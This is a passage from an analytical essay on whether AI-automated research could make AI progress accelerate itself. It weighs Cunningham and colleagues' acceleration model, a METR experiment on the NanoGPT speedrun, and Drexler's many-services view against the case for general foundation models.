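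Averaging over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, growth would be about 17% per point, above the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues use. The calculation is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way. Two of those researchers said much the same in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They called the calibration very loose and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They also did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

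### What could stall the research loop

Acceleration might come in spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that each take 50 hours of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it a thousand times faster cuts it only to 50.05. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the first process too. Some improvements also have limits. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

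Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. They are responding to a common observation that agents can now contribute to research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. A METR experiment reported by The Decoder suggests what happens when few easy improvements are left. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and humans needed very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models started from a highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions, though they might have done better on a less optimised program.

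### Does the research loop need a generalist?

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the condition for acceleration includes only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. A system that was superb at optimising training code but useless at law or medicine could therefore drive the acceleration by itself. Broader abilities might then lag, particularly where progress depends on scarce data or where success is hard to check.

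Drexler also expected specialised tools to automate AI research step by step, without a single general agent that improves itself. The gradual part of this prediction has held up well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote code themselves, then got short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that can write and edit whole files. But these agents run on Claude, a general-purpose model, so the most prominent research tools are less specialised than Drexler expected.

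Generality could still be necessary. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow research agents might improve benchmark scores without making major breakthroughs, which may require something like vision or taste. If broad knowledge helps a system choose which problems to work on, a generalist could keep the loop going where a specialist would stall. This is probably the best argument that a generalist's lead could feed on itself, but it is still a conjecture.

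Even then, better training methods would also improve specialists. The laboratory that found these methods first could use them to build either kind of model, and it would benefit most, at least until its rivals caught up.

### Many services or one system?

The same disagreement underlies an older dispute about the form that advanced AI will take. Drexler argued in 2019 that it would consist of many task-focused services, including services that develop new services. Together they could do anything a single general system could do. He gave three main reasons:

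- Many bodies of knowledge have little to do with each other. Organic chemistry and financial management are examples, so separate systems can learn them in parallel and lose little.
- Transfer was difficult even between similar games, which made it unlikely that one network would gain much from learning to drive and to converse.
- Developers can test a focused component thoroughly and reuse it in many products.

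Drexler wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default," and he expected diminishing returns from making one system cover the full range of human knowledge. But one of his examples suggests that broader training can help. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a driving system trained only on roads may not learn to expect it. Drexler's solution was a separate component that learns about human behaviour in many settings, but another would be to train one network on both roads and playgrounds.

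By 2023 it was clear that Drexler's report had missed the importance of *foundation models*, large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A revision of his picture from that year keeps the many services but builds them from a few foundation models. In its main example, training a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each adaptation. The general approach is cheaper from the second task on. Automation would therefore spread suddenly after a long wait, and a few companies would control the base models. Specialized models would survive because compressed, fine-tuned models cost less to run, except in jobs that need very broad abilities, such as running a company. The hundredth adaptation still costs $1 billion, so the savings in this example come from sharing the cost of the general model and don't require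 compounding.

Branwen went further and saw Gato as strong evidence for single general systems. He expected much larger networks, trained on every kind of software interaction, to learn useful tasks almost instantly and cover all the niches too small to justify a specialist model. In a separate exchange, an opponent claimed that a network trained only on DNA sequences would predict DNA better than one of the same size trained on both DNA and computer code. Branwen thought this was not obvious, and largely irrelevant even if true.

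Drexler's prediction about separately trained systems has held up worst. One language model now translates, summarises and writes code, and he has conceded that this significantly, but not decisively, weakens his case against combining many abilities in one system. His expectation that developers would keep tailoring systems to particular tasks has held up better, since they still make specialised versions of general-purpose models.

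The revision fits current practice most closely. UMA reached its best-known materials score after fine-tuning, and robot developers routinely adapt pretrained models. The revision may even overstate the need for fine-tuning, since GPT-4 overtook Med-PaLM 2 with better prompts and no fine-tuning.

Branwen was right that poor early results would not stop general models from improving. Results on unfamiliar tasks, such as SIMA 2's first attempts at ASKA, also support his view. Evidence from other fields is divided on the question about DNA and code. Specialists of equal size beat the generalist in MoEMB and in Kim's Atari world models, but UMA's largest joint model usually beat specialists of its own size. Compounding requires new tasks to become easier to learn, and Branwen's prediction of almost instant learning would come closest to this if it came true across many kinds of task. In robotics,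 the main support for that prediction so far is Generalist AI's own claim about GEN-1.5.
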